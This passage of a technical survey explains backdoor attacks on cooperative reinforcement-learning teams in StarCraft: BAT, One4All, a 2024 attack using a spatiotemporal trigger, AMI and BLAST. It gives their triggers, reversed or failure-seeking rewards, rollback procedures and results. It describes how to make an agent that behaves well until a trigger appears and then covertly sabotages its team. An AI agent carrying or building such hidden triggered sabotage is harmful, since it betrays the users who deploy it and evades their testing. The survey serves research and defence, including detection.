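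For example, suppose the penalty for acting is α = 0.2, and a trigger action raises the average novelty by 0.15 at the next step and by 0.10 at the step after. With γ = 0.99, the gain is 0.15 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.249, which exceeds the penalty, so the policy learns to act. When no teammate is close enough to observe the action, it incurs the penalty and gains nothing, so the policy learns to wait. REINFORCE trains the policy by making a decision more likely when the rewards that follow exceed another network's prediction.

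The trigger policy decides only when to act. The adversary agent's main policy chooses the action, using one extra input bit that is 1 when both dₜ and y are 1. This bit allows the same network to score the same actions differently. Training reverses the rewards that follow the trigger action, so the agent learns whichever action best sets up the team's failure, without the attacker specifying one in advance.

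#### Training both kinds of behaviour

Training begins with a benign period in which y stays at 0, while the team learns to win and the trainable encoder learns what normal play looks like. This period lasts four million steps on the map 8m and six to eight million on MMM. For 3s_vs_3z, the paper gives one million, but it also says the period fills the first half of a 20-million-step run, so the intended figure is probably ten million.

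After that, y is 1 in about half of the episodes. Each finished episode goes into one of two *replay buffers*, which store past episodes for the learning algorithm to reuse. One holds benign episodes and the other holds *abnormal* ones, which contain at least one trigger action. If the adversary agent had permission to act but never did, the episode counts as benign.

Each round of training draws a batch of 32 episodes from each buffer. QMIX trains the team on the benign batch with the true rewards, and the same batch updates the trainable encoder. In the abnormal batch, the attacker reverses the sign of every reward that follows a trigger action, and QMIX trains the team on the modified batch. The abnormal batch also trains the trigger policy.

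BAT reverses the reward for the whole team, so one agent's contribution does not disappear among eight. This also means poisoning half of the training data, compared with 5% in Fang and colleagues' attack on 8m. That may not matter to a contractor who runs the whole training process, but an attacker who can alter only some of the data could not use BAT in this form.

#### What BAT achieved

Chen and colleagues tested BAT on 8m, 3s_vs_3z and MMM. In 3s_vs_3z, three Stalkers face three Zealots. In MMM, the team has seven marines, two marauders and a medivac, which heals the others. The researchers ran three experiments on MMM, one each with a marauder, a marine and the medivac as the adversary agent. Every experiment used five random seeds.

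They compared BAT with two earlier methods that they had adapted to teams. In their version of the attack by Yang and colleagues, the adversary agent performs one trigger action at a random moment, and the rewards after it are reversed. In their version of *BACKDOORL* by Wang and colleagues, the adversary agent performs five or ten trigger actions at random times, and its teammates learn by imitating a winning policy before the trigger and a losing one after it.

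In four of the five scenarios, BAT produced teams that usually won without the trigger and usually lost with it. The first adapted method gave unstable results. Whenever the team became good at winning, training on abnormal episodes damaged its normal play. Teams trained with the adapted *BACKDOORL* kept winning without the trigger but often failed to lose when it appeared. According to Chen and colleagues, both results occurred because the teammates' observations hardly differed between benign and abnormal episodes, so the two kinds of training worked against each other. Ten trigger actions caused more failures than five, which supports this explanation.

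The exception was MMM with a marine as the adversary agent, where BAT did no better than *BACKDOORL*. The teammates' observations were about as novel in abnormal episodes as in benign ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that a marine matters too little in that team to affect what the others see, and that an attacker should choose a more influential unit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack worked on 8m, where the adversary agent is also a marine, one of eight.

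To test whether the novelty reward was necessary, they replaced it with random numbers between 0 and 1. Both winning and losing became erratic, which they took as evidence that the real novelty reward helps the trigger policy act at useful moments. But with random numbers, a trigger action still incurs the penalty α and brings no extra reward on average, so the best policy is never to take one. A fairer control would have kept the number of trigger actions the same and randomised only their timing.

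Their most informative experiment compared three teams, each over 128 episodes. The first was entirely clean. The second combined the backdoored adversary agent with clean teammates, and the third was the full BAT team. Without the signal, all of them averaged between 18.6 and 19.8 points out of 20. With the signal, the results were very different:

| Scenario | Clean team | Adversary agent with clean teammates | Full BAT team | Share of the full loss that occurs with clean teammates |
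|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 18.65 | 8.90 | 0.66 | 54% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 18.71 | 6.88 | 0.05 | 63% |
| MMM, marauder | 19.20 | 7.21 | 0.77 | 65% |
| MMM, medivac | 19.18 | 12.26 | 1.11 | 38% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the gap between the second and third teams. After the trigger, clean teammates keep trying to win, while backdoored ones give up and barely damage the enemy. This difference is good evidence that the teammates' backdoors work.

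In three of the four scenarios, backdooring only the adversary agent caused more than half of the loss. On 8m, the team then scored 8.90 points, close to the 10.05 in the *BLAST* example, where the attackers trained one marine to make a team with seven clean teammates lose. The comparison is rough, because the learning algorithms differ and Chen and colleagues give no winning rates for this test. Their adversary agent had also trained alongside teammates that helped it lose, so its training did not require it to learn how to make clean teammates lose.

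#### The drawback of an unusual trigger

Fang and colleagues class BAT's trigger as out-of-distribution, meaning the environment would not normally produce it. The trigger doesn't meet Ashcraft and Karra's definition of that term, because every trigger action is a legal move in the unmodified game. But the label is partly right, since BAT rewards the adversary agent for showing its teammates things they don't see in normal play. This reward keeps the two kinds of training separate, but it also gives defenders a possible way to detect the trigger. A user with access to clean games could train her own pair of encoders and flag episodes with high novelty.

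In the four scenarios where BAT worked well, the difference in novelty between abnormal and benign episodes rose during training. Chen and colleagues concede that the rise may not be large, because the adversary agent performs so few trigger actions. The number of trigger actions per episode fell during training, which was the purpose of the penalty α.

The journal version, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026), calls the method "action perturbation" to distinguish it from "vision perturbation", in which the attacker edits what the victim sees. It adds advice on deploying such teams and a study of defences.

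### One4All: one agent and a distance

One4All needs only one backdoored agent. According to Fang and colleagues, the trigger is a condition on distance, and the attacker trains the agent by maximising its reward for a chosen action. When the condition holds, the agent performs that action and the team fails at its task. Yu and colleagues write that One4All includes two techniques, SNPA and TAPA, which manipulate a single agent's observations or its reward function. The reward for a chosen action is presumably part of TAPA.

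Rewarding one agent directly for an action avoids the problem of the shared reward. In the two-action game with eight players, a private reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for the other makes the target action worth 2 more to the agent, compared with 0.075 more under the shared average. The agent will learn the action reliably, but this does not guarantee that the action harms the team, just as reliable learning did not guarantee harm for the Atari agents in *TrojDRL*.

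Distance is a convenient trigger because the agents in a game like SMAC already observe how far away other units are, so an attacker who controls one of those units can activate the backdoor by moving it. But units in a battle constantly move closer together and further apart, so they may meet the trigger condition by accident during ordinary play. If this happens on 2% of steps, the backdoor fires on those steps without an attacker, and the team's normal performance suffers.

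Narrowing the range of distances or lengthening the trigger would make it less likely to occur by accident. If five conditions each hold on 2% of steps, independently of one another, the chance that all five hold in succession is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. The real chance is higher because positions on neighbouring steps are closely related, but a sequence is still much less likely to occur by accident than a single distance.

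### What stood in the way of a cheaper attack

Fang and colleagues criticise the earlier attacks for poisoning every agent, for needing extra networks to activate the backdoor, or for ignoring how agents influence one another. They aim the first criticism at MARNet, but it also applies to BAT, because BAT's attacker has to poison all the adversary agent's teammates.

The criticism about additional networks concerns BAT. Its two encoders are needed only in training, but the adversary agent has to keep the trigger policy after deployment. This policy is a recurrent network with almost the same structure as the agent's main policy. The main policy also has an input that no teammate has. A user who compared the agents' networks would find the extra network and the extra input without running a game. *BACKDOORL* had avoided a similar giveaway by merging everything into one network, but BAT's adversary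 agent keeps its parts separate.

Influencing other agents is the harder problem, because clean teammates may compensate for a single backdoored agent. One4All rewards the backdoored agent for its own action, regardless of how the others respond. BAT measures influence only on what the teammates observe, and a new observation may not change their actions. For example, a marine that sees a teammate standing in an odd place may still do best to shoot the nearest enemy. BAT avoids this problem by training the teammates to respond. An attacker who leaves the teammates clean has to find behaviour for the backdoored agent that changes their actions without such training.

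## 2024: Rewarding one agent for changing its teammates' actions

In 2024, Yu and colleagues proposed finding such behaviour directly by rewarding the backdoored agent during poisoned training whenever it changes a teammate's action. The attacker starts with a team that already plays well, then retrains one agent, k, while keeping the others frozen, so agent k can influence its teammates only through what they observe. The retrained agent needs none of BAT's extra parts.

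### A trigger spread over five steps

The trigger developed out of an earlier attack on a single agent. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) put a backdoor in a scheduler that assigns jobs to ten virtual machines in a simulated cloud. Their trigger was a set of conditions on how successive inputs relate, such as d₁ − d₂ < 20 and d₃ − d₂ > 10 for three consecutive readings. Such a trigger cannot be detected from a single reading, and an ordinary customer could produce it by sending the right series of jobs. They also limited the misbehaviour to a chosen number of steps, because an agent that never recovers is easier to notice. Both the trigger and the misbehaviour lasted at most ten steps, because recurrent networks need more training to remember anything longer.

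The 2024 attack adds positions to this idea. A *spatiotemporal trigger* combines a logical formula about where the attacker's unit stands relative to the backdoored agent with the sequence of moves that the unit makes. On the StarCraft map 8m, with (xᵉ, yᵉ) for the enemy marine's position and (xᵇ, yᵇ) for the backdoored agent's, the trigger is:

| Step | xᵉ − xᵇ | yᵉ − yᵇ | Enemy's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
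| t − 4 | 8.8 to 9.0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | west |
| t − 3 | 6.1 to 6.3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | east |
| t − 2 | 8.8 to 9.0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | west |
| t − 1 | 6.1 to 6.3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | east |
| t | 8.8 to 9.0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | free |

All ten conditions must hold. SMAC agents see up to a distance of nine, so the enemy starts at the edge of the backdoored agent's view, then moves closer and back to the edge twice. No teammate has to see this, which avoids the problem that Chen and colleagues built their trigger policy to solve.

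The conditions concern relative positions, so the backdoored agent's own movement can break the pattern. If it steps sideways halfway through, the enemy is no longer within the required band, which is only 0.2 wide. In training, the researchers look for a visible enemy that already meets the conditions for the first step, control it for the rest of the sequence, and then return it to the game's built-in controller. They don't report how often they find such an enemy or how often the sequence succeeds. An opposing player would have to reach the starting position on its own and could not control what the backdoored agent did in the meantime.

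The attack period starts when the last condition holds and lasts 20 steps. Agent k trains on a modified reward during this period, and then the ordinary reward returns. In the poisoned battle that Yu and colleagues chart, the attack period runs from step 11 to step 30. The clean battle they compare it with ends at step 31, with four of the team's marines still alive. On this map, 20 steps therefore cover nearly all the rest of the fight, and the experiments don't show whether a team could recover from a shorter attack.

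### Reversing the reward within its range

Outside the attack period, agent k trains on the true team reward Rₜ, which lies between R_min and R_max. During the attack period, its reward has two components. One is the *reversed reward*:

rₜʳᵉᵛ = R_max + R_min − Rₜ

If team rewards lie between 0 and 10, negating them (−Rₜ) gives values between −10 and 0. Adding R_max + R_min, which is 10 here, shifts them back to the original range. The best outcome then earns 0, the worst earns 10, and a reward of 5 stays the same. The cloud scheduler's rewards lay between 0 and 1, so its reversed reward was 1 − rₜ.

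Yu and colleagues keep the range the same to limit damage to the agent's normal play. This is plausible because one network has to predict returns both with and without the trigger, but they don't compare their formula with plain negation.

The added constant also changes what the agent learns to prefer. If the battle lasts for m more steps of the attack period, the discounted sum of the reversed rewards is

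(R_max + R_min) × (1 − γᵐ) / (1 − γ) − (Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + … + γᵐ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₘ₋₁)

The bracket at the end contains the true rewards, which plain negation would also subtract. The rest of the formula depends only on how long the battle lasts. With γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γᵐ) / (1 − γ) is 9.6 for ten steps and 18.2 for twenty. Because R_max + R_min is positive in SMAC, the agent earns more from a long, uneventful battle than from a quick defeat. *BACKDOORL*, by contrast, used a negative constant to make its agent lose quickly. Yu and colleagues describe their aim as a quick loss, but in the battle they illustrate, the backdoored marine leaves the fighting and is the last of its team to die, perhaps partly because their constant is positive. A stalemate also achieves the attacker's goal, because SMAC counts a timeout as a defeat.

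Returns can exceed their normal range even when each reward stays within its own. If R_max is the largest reward the game can give, a team normally earns it at most once per battle, when it receives the 200-point bonus for winning. Under the reversed reward, the agent earns R_max at every step in which its team does no damage. The network therefore has to predict much larger returns after the trigger than before it, which may undo some of the benefit of keeping rewards within their normal range.

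### Counting changed actions

To extend the damage beyond the backdoored agent, Yu and colleagues added an *action-discrepancy term*, which counts the teammates whose next action differs from the one they would have chosen if agent k had acted normally:

rₜᵈⁱˢ = Σᵢ d(âᵢ,ₜ₊₁, aᵢ,ₜ₊₁)

The sum runs over all teammates. The action aᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is what teammate i does after agent k takes the action its clean policy would choose, and âᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is what the teammate does after agent k takes the backdoored policy's action. The function d is 0 if the two teammate actions are the same and 1 if they differ. On 8m, the sum is between 0 and 7.

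A teammate cannot take both actions in the same battle, so the simulator has to play the step twice:

1. Save the game state, the teammates' observations and the hidden states of the recurrent networks.
2. Let agent k take the clean policy's action while its teammates take their own. Record what each teammate observes next and which action it then chooses.
3. Return the game and the hidden states to the saved point.
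4. Let agent k take the backdoored policy's action while its teammates repeat the actions from step 2. Record their next choices again.
5. Count the teammates whose choices differ.

This procedure, called *rollback*, must include the hidden states. Otherwise, the teammates' memories would still contain the first version of the step, and that alone might change their actions in the second version.

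The comparison works well for VDN and QMIX, where each trained agent picks its highest-scoring action. An agent that samples its action from a probability distribution might choose differently the second time even if it observed the same thing, so the count could include changes that agent k did not cause.

Yu and colleagues rescale the count to the same range as the reversed reward and combine the two:

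rₜ = (1 − λ) rₜʳᵉᵛ + λ rₜᵈⁱˢ

λ ranges from 0, where only the reversed reward matters, to 1, where only the count does. The main experiments use λ = 0.5. The researchers say λ balances long-term damage to the team against short-term influence on the teammates.

### The origin of one-way influence

Rewarding influence began as a way to improve cooperation. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents extra reward for changing what other agents did. They measured influence by how far another agent's action probabilities would have shifted if the first agent had acted differently. In two games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off, groups with the extra reward collected more in total. In one game, an agent learned to move only when apples were available, so a neighbour could learn from its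 movements about apples outside the neighbour's view. But Jaques and colleagues warned that an agent might also influence others in a non-cooperative way.

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) made harmful influence on teammates the attacker's goal. Their attack, called AMI, assumes that the attacker controls one member of a team and that the other members have finished training. She doesn't know her teammates' network parameters or rewards, so she trains a separate network to predict their next actions.

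Li and colleagues found that *mutual information*, a common measure of influence, worked badly for this purpose. For the hostile agent's action a and a victim's next action a′, it is

I(a; a′) = H(a′) − H(a′ | a)

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and H(a′ | a) is the unpredictability that remains once a is known. Both are calculated for a given game state and given current actions of the victims. The hostile agent can increase I by reducing H(a′ | a), which only requires its own actions to match what the victims were going to do anyway. For example, if it retreats exactly when they are about to retreat, its action predicts theirs perfectly but changes nothing. Li and colleagues therefore dropped H(a′ | a) and kept H(a′), which they call *minority influence*. In one test on simulated robot joints, an attack that kept both did worse than one with no influence reward at all.

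They then steered the victims towards specific harmful actions instead of only making them unpredictable. A second learning agent works out, by trial and error, which action each victim should take to make the team do as badly as possible. The hostile agent earns rewards both for moving the victims towards those actions and for the damage itself.

AMI outperformed earlier attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle, its victims reached the enemy at different times and spread their fire over many targets. Li and colleagues also tested it on ten real robots that had learned to gather in one place. AMI was the only attack that drew a robot away from the group to join the hostile robot.

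Li and colleagues classify AMI as a test-time attack, not a backdoor. The hostile agent does harm from the start, without a trigger, so a user who tested the team with that agent in it could see the team fail.

Yu and colleagues based their action-discrepancy term on AMI's one-way influence, but they calculated it by comparing two simulated versions of the same step. This meant they didn't need a network to predict the teammates' actions. Only agent k's action differs between the two versions, so agent k earns nothing by matching what its teammates were about to do. Yu and colleagues also left out AMI's target actions, so only the reversed reward distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. Li and colleagues had included target actions because arbitrary changes to the victims' actions do not guarantee that the team will fail.

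### An example with two teammates

Suppose agent k has two teammates and the team reward lies between 0 and 10. The trigger has just appeared, and both teammates are shooting at enemy 3. Under the clean policy, agent k would also shoot at enemy 3. Agent k could instead hold fire, retreat where its teammates can see it, or kill enemy 5, which is nearly dead.

If agent k retreats, one teammate follows it. If agent k kills enemy 5, both teammates change targets because they face one fewer enemy. Retreating therefore changes 1 teammate action, and killing enemy 5 changes 2. Rescaling these counts to a maximum of 10 gives 5 and 10.

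| Agent k's action | Team reward | Reversed reward | Changed actions | Rescaled count | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot at enemy 3 (normal) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hold fire | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Retreat in view | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | **6** |
| Kill enemy 5 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 5.5 |

At λ = 0, holding fire and retreating are equally good, at 7 each. The reversed reward at this step can't distinguish them because the teammate that follows agent k has not yet missed its next shot. At λ = 0.5, the count breaks the tie in favour of retreating, which pulls a second fighter out of the battle. At λ = 1, the best action is to kill enemy 5, which changes the most actions but helps the team. Killing enemy 5 overtakes retreating when

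(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × 10 > (1 − λ) × 7 + λ × 5

or λ > 6/11, about 0.55.

The example covers only one step. In training, the agent maximises the discounted sum of such rewards, so the teammate's missed shots would eventually affect the reversed reward too. The action-discrepancy term gives the agent a signal one step after its action, and Yu and colleagues included it to help the agent find misleading actions quickly.

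### The training loop

The training program marks each new episode as poisoned with 5% probability and as clean otherwise. Agent k usually follows its current policy but takes a random action 5% of the time to keep discovering alternatives.

In a poisoned episode, the program tries to perform the trigger with an enemy marine. If the trigger completes, a counter starts at 20 and falls by one at each step. The modified reward replaces the true one only while the counter is above zero.

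As in BAT, clean and poisoned episodes go into separate replay buffers. Each update uses a batch of 32 episodes from a single buffer, the poisoned one with a probability of 5% and the clean one otherwise. About one update in twenty therefore uses only poisoned episodes, whereas if all the episodes were in one buffer, an average batch would contain one or two poisoned episodes.

The poisoning rate is 5%, but the share of data that is modified is smaller. An episode marked as poisoned goes into the poisoned buffer even if no enemy was in the right place to perform the trigger. Also, if a battle lasts about 30 steps and the attack period covers 20 of them, at most about 3% of all steps have modified rewards.

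The buffers store only agent k's observations and actions, along with the game state and reward. This suggests the update treats the frozen teammates as part of the environment, as in a single-agent problem.

### Results on 8m

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on one map, 8m, against teams trained with VDN and QMIX. The clean teams won 95.6% and 96.8% of their battles, respectively. Early in retraining, the backdoored teams' results without the trigger dipped slightly and then recovered, while their results with the trigger kept falling. At λ = 0.5, the final attack success rates were 91.6% for VDN and 90.7% for QMIX. The clean performance variance rates, which this paper calculates from wins, were 3.7% and 3.9%. The backdoored VDN team therefore won about 92% of battles without the trigger and 8% with it, and the backdoored QMIX team won about 93% without it and 9% with it.

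The clean teammates' behaviour fits the purpose of the action-discrepancy term. As in the *BLAST* battles, some moved out of position when the backdoored marine left. During the attack period, the team also attacked less, moved more and stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time. Li and colleagues had seen AMI's victims scatter their fire in the same way. However, some of these changes could result from having one fewer fighter, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many actions changed on average.

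They also varied λ while keeping everything else the same:

| λ | Attack success, VDN | Clean loss, VDN | Attack success, QMIX | Clean loss, QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reversed reward only) | 79.1% | 3.8% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 90.6% | 4.8% | 82.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 3.7% | 90.7% | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 68.6% | 2.7% | 70.0% | 6.1% |
| 1 (changed actions only) | 13.2% | 1.7% | 11.2% | 1.8% |

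"Clean loss" is the clean performance variance rate. At λ = 0.5, adding the action-discrepancy term to the reversed reward reduced the share of triggered battles that the teams won from about 20% to 8% for VDN and from 30% to 9% for QMIX.

The reward for changing teammates' actions barely works on its own. At λ = 1, the teams still won about 83% and 86% of their battles after the trigger. A count of the changed actions would have shown whether the agent changed many without doing much harm or failed to change many at all. Either way, the seven clean marines coped well with a teammate that earned nothing for fighting during the attack period.

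Yu and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. *BLAST*, a later attack by Fang and colleagues, allows a rough check. It replaces the reversed reward but keeps the action-discrepancy term, so at λ = 1 the two attacks should use the same reward. At that setting, against VDN on 8m, BLAST had an attack success rate of 16.4%, compared with 13.2% for Yu and colleagues' attack. If repeating an experiment can shift the result by three percentage points, the one-point difference between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 for VDN means little. The clean losses for QMIX, which rise and fall without a clear pattern, are probably also partly noise. The collapse at λ = 1 is far too large to be due to chance.

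### Costs and delayed effects

Chen and colleagues had rejected rollback for BAT because it takes a lot of extra computation, is impossible outside a simulator, and misses long-term effects. This attack needs little extra simulation because only steps in the attack period are played twice. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this adds about 3% to the number of simulated steps, plus the time needed to save and restore the game. The deployed agent doesn't need rollback because it no longer calculates rewards. An attacker still can't use rollback in training without a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state.

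The action-discrepancy term misses long-term effects, which is a more serious weakness. At each step, it compares two versions that both start from the current situation, including any damage the backdoored agent has already done. If a teammate follows the agent out of position and would keep walking whatever the agent did next, the agent is rewarded only for the teammate's first wrong step. But if the agent can make a teammate switch back and forth between two equally good targets, it is rewarded for every switch, although the team loses little.

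The reversed reward covers many of the delayed effects. It reflects the damage the team fails to do when a teammate's later actions change, though it doesn't measure the changes themselves. The lost damage matters more to an attacker than the number of changed actions. If a marine leaves its position at step 12 and dies at step 20, the team does less damage from then on, and the backdoored agent's reward rises. At γ = 0.99, a reward eight steps away keeps 92% of its value, so the agent can learn to prefer the action that started the sequence.

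But the reversed reward covers these effects only within the attack period. After 20 steps, the true reward returns and the backdoored agent benefits from a victory again, so in a longer battle its highest-reward strategy might be to stall the team for 20 steps and then help it win. This matters less on 8m, where the fight is usually almost over by then. The reversed reward also depends on what the whole team does, so it only weakly indicates which of agent k's actions caused a loss several steps later.

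In research on ordinary cooperation, a slightly longer comparison has helped. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded agents for affecting where their teammates ended up and how they fared, to make the team stronger. On three SMAC maps, teams won 82.5% of battles on average when the comparison covered one step and 88.8% when it covered three. *MAGIC* used a learned model of the game instead of rollback, and the model's errors grew as it predicted further ahead. With ten steps, the average fell to 68.2%, below the 75.6% of teams trained without any influence reward. These results concern helpful influence, so they don't show how much a longer comparison would have strengthened the attack.

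The MAGIC experiments also support the objection that influence can help or hurt a team. MAGIC multiplies the influence reward by a factor between 0 and 1 that is larger when the team does better than expected. Without this factor, the average win rate fell from 88.8% to 84.4%.

The 2024 attack has no such filter. It adds the count to the reversed reward, so enough harmless changes can outweigh real damage. In the example, this happens with killing enemy 5 once λ exceeds 0.55. It may also explain why the attack success rate fell sharply when λ rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Fang and colleagues extended the attack in 2025, keeping the count and the weighted sum but replacing the reversed reward with a failure-observation term, which rewards the agent for bringing its teammates closer to situations recorded when the team did badly.

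## 2025: Rewarding one agent for pushing teammates toward recorded failures

In the 2024 attack, the reversed reward depended only on what the team achieved at each step. If the team did no damage, the backdoored agent received the same reward whether its teammates were safe or surrounded. In BLAST, Fang and colleagues replaced this reward with the failure-observation term, which depends on the teammates' situations. They reason that agents usually fail because they have entered a bad situation or come close to one, and that an agent's observation describes its situation. The preprint dates from January 2025, and a peer-reviewed IEEE journal published the work in 2026.

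BLAST takes its trigger on the map 8m, action-discrepancy term, rollback procedure and training loop from the attack by Yu and colleagues. Comparing the two attacks therefore nearly isolates the effect of BLAST's new term.

### Finding a failure to aim for

Before retraining agent k, the attacker searches recorded games for a failure:

1. Run the clean team in the simulator. Fang and colleagues also had the agents act with some randomness, so that the recordings would include situations a well-trained team seldom enters.
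2. At each step, store a *transition*: all the agents' observations oₜ, their actions aₜ, their next observations oₜ₊₁ and the team reward Rₜ.
3. Sort the transitions by reward, from lowest to highest.
4. Take the next observations from the transition at the top of the list. Teammate i's part of them becomes its *failure observation*, oᵢᶠᵃⁱˡ.

The next observations describe the situation the low-scoring step led to. All the teammates' targets come from the same moment in the same game.

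*Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) had used almost the same rule, though the BLAST preprint doesn't cite it. Its test-time attack slightly distorted what the agents in a trained team observed, choosing each distortion so that a learned model of the environment predicted a next state close to the failure state. Most of the experiments used simulated robots in which different agents controlled different joints or legs. Failure states taken from recorded data worked as well as or better than ones specified by hand, such as a walking robot whose height is zero because it has fallen over.

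A robot rewarded for running fast earns a different reward at almost every step, so the lowest reward in a million steps probably marks a real failure. In SMAC, the lowest reward is a weaker sign of failure. According to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), SMAC's rewards are never negative, because the team earns points for damage and kills but loses none for its own casualties. Every step in which the team does no damage therefore earns the lowest possible reward, 0. Those steps can include the end of a total defeat, but they also include the start of a battle, when both armies are at full strength and out of range.

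The rule includes no way to choose among tied transitions. If the sort keeps them in collection order, as many standard sorting routines do, the target is probably an opening step of the first recorded battle, before anything has gone wrong. Pursuit has the same problem, because every step in which no agent touches an evader ties for the lowest reward.

The choice of target affects what agent k learns. A target from a total defeat rewards it for getting its teammates hurt or isolated, while a target from an opening step rewards it for keeping them healthy and away from the enemy. Avoiding the enemy can also lose the battle, since SMAC counts a timeout as a defeat, but this strategy differs from the one Fang and colleagues describe. The paper doesn't show which observations the rule selected.

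### The term and its weight

During the attack period, the failure-observation term is

rₜᶠᵃⁱˡ = −Σᵢ ‖ôᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − oᵢᶠᵃⁱˡ‖

The sum runs over agent k's teammates, and ôᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is what teammate i observes after agent k follows the backdoored policy. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The term is zero if every teammate observes exactly its target and negative otherwise.

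Fang and colleagues rescale this term and the action-discrepancy term to the range of the team reward, then combine them as before:

rₜ = (1 − λ) rₜᶠᵃⁱˡ + λ rₜᵈⁱˢ

The main experiments again use λ = 0.5. At λ = 0, the attacker wouldn't need rollback, because the failure-observation term requires only one version of each step. She would still need to read every teammate's observations during training.

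The sum excludes agent k's own observation, so agent k gains nothing by moving only itself closer to a recorded failure. However, its teammates' observations include agent k whenever it is in view, so it can easily change their observations.

### An example with three-number observations

Suppose agent k has two teammates, A and B, and each teammate observes only three numbers between 0 and 1: its own health, agent k's health and the health of the enemy it is fighting. *SMAClite* (2023) explains that SMAC sets all the numbers describing a unit to zero when that unit is dead or out of sight.

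The failure observation for both teammates is (0.2, 0, 1), which means the teammate is nearly dead, can't see agent k and faces an unhurt enemy. At present, A has health 0.8, sees agent k at 0.8 and faces an unhurt enemy. B is too far away for agent k to affect, so it observes (0.5, 0, 0.6) in every case. Its distance from the failure observation is √(0.3² + 0² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

A marine has 45 hit points and each shot removes 6, so one shot lowers a marine's health by about 0.13. If agent k steps back while A can still see it, the enemy shoots A, and A retreats instead of firing. Agent k's other options leave both teammates' actions unchanged.

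| Agent k's action | A's next observation | A's distance | rₜᶠᵃⁱˡ | Rescaled to 0–10 | Rescaled count of changed actions | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot A's enemy (normal) | (0.80, 0.80, 0.87) | 1.01 | −1.51 | 5.4 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Hold fire | (0.80, 0.80, 1) | 1.00 | −1.50 | 5.4 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Step back in view | (0.67, 0.80, 1) | 0.93 | −1.43 | 5.6 | 5 | **5.3** |
| Step out of sight | (0.80, 0, 1) | 0.60 | −1.10 | 6.6 | 0 | 3.3 |

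The rescaling gives 10 points when both teammates match their targets and 0 points when their combined distance from the targets is 3.25, the maximum possible.

With the failure-observation term alone, agent k does best by stepping out of sight. This moves A's observation much closer to the target, although A is no worse off than if agent k had held fire. Getting A shot changes the distance much less. At λ = 0.5, the count of changed actions reverses this ranking, and agent k does best by retreating where A can see it. This may be why the trained agents stayed in view of their teammates. Their behaviour at λ = 0 would help test this, but Fang and colleagues report only success rates for that setting.

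### Does distance track danger?

Real observations have the same weakness on a larger scale. A SMAC agent receives the distance, relative position and health of each unit in view, among other things. When a unit moves out of sight, all of these numbers become zero, while a damaging shot changes one number by 0.13. The distance between observations therefore depends heavily on which units each agent can see.

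Direction also matters. If the enemy stood to the north in the recorded failure, an equally dangerous enemy to the south produces an observation far from the target. Because the target is a single recorded moment, the term gives less credit for other ways of losing that are just as bad.

Research on reaching goals has found similar problems. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes *temporal distance*, the number of steps an agent needs to get from one state to another, as a better measure of progress than straight-line distance. In a maze, for example, a goal just behind a wall is close in space but many steps away. *ChronoSRL* (2026) trained agents to estimate the number of steps, and in its hardest ant maze the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the steps the agent actually needed.

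*Time-to-Goal* (2026) examined planners that prefer states with a smaller squared distance to the goal. When the goal was far off, states at different numbers of steps from it had similar average distances, so distance gave the planner little guidance. The marines may face the same difficulty when the trigger appears early in a battle they are winning, because they are then far from any real failure.

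None of these results comes from StarCraft, and even a crude distance can be useful. If the target came from a total defeat, most of its entries would be zero, so almost anything that scattered or killed the team would bring the teammates closer to it.

### Results on three maps

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST against VDN, QMIX and MAPPO on the maps 8m, 3m and 2s3z. Each side has three marines on 3m, and two Stalkers and three Zealots on 2s3z. The poisoning rate was 5% and the attack period was 20 steps on 8m and 3m, compared with 2% and 40 steps on 2s3z.

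| Map | Algorithm | Clean team wins | Backdoored team wins, no trigger | Backdoored team wins, trigger | Attack success rate | Relative loss of wins without trigger | Episode reward, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% | 2.0% | 10.05 |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% | 3.4% | 9.67 |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% | 6.1% | 11.24 |
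| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 2.73 |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 100% | 3.2% | 2.28 |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 86.5% | 3.5% | 5.92 |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 9.98 |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 98.0% | 3.2% | 9.86 |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 83.0% | 7.3% | 11.70 |

(For VDN on 2s3z, the paper prints a loss of 4.6% without the trigger, but its own winning rates give 1.6%.)

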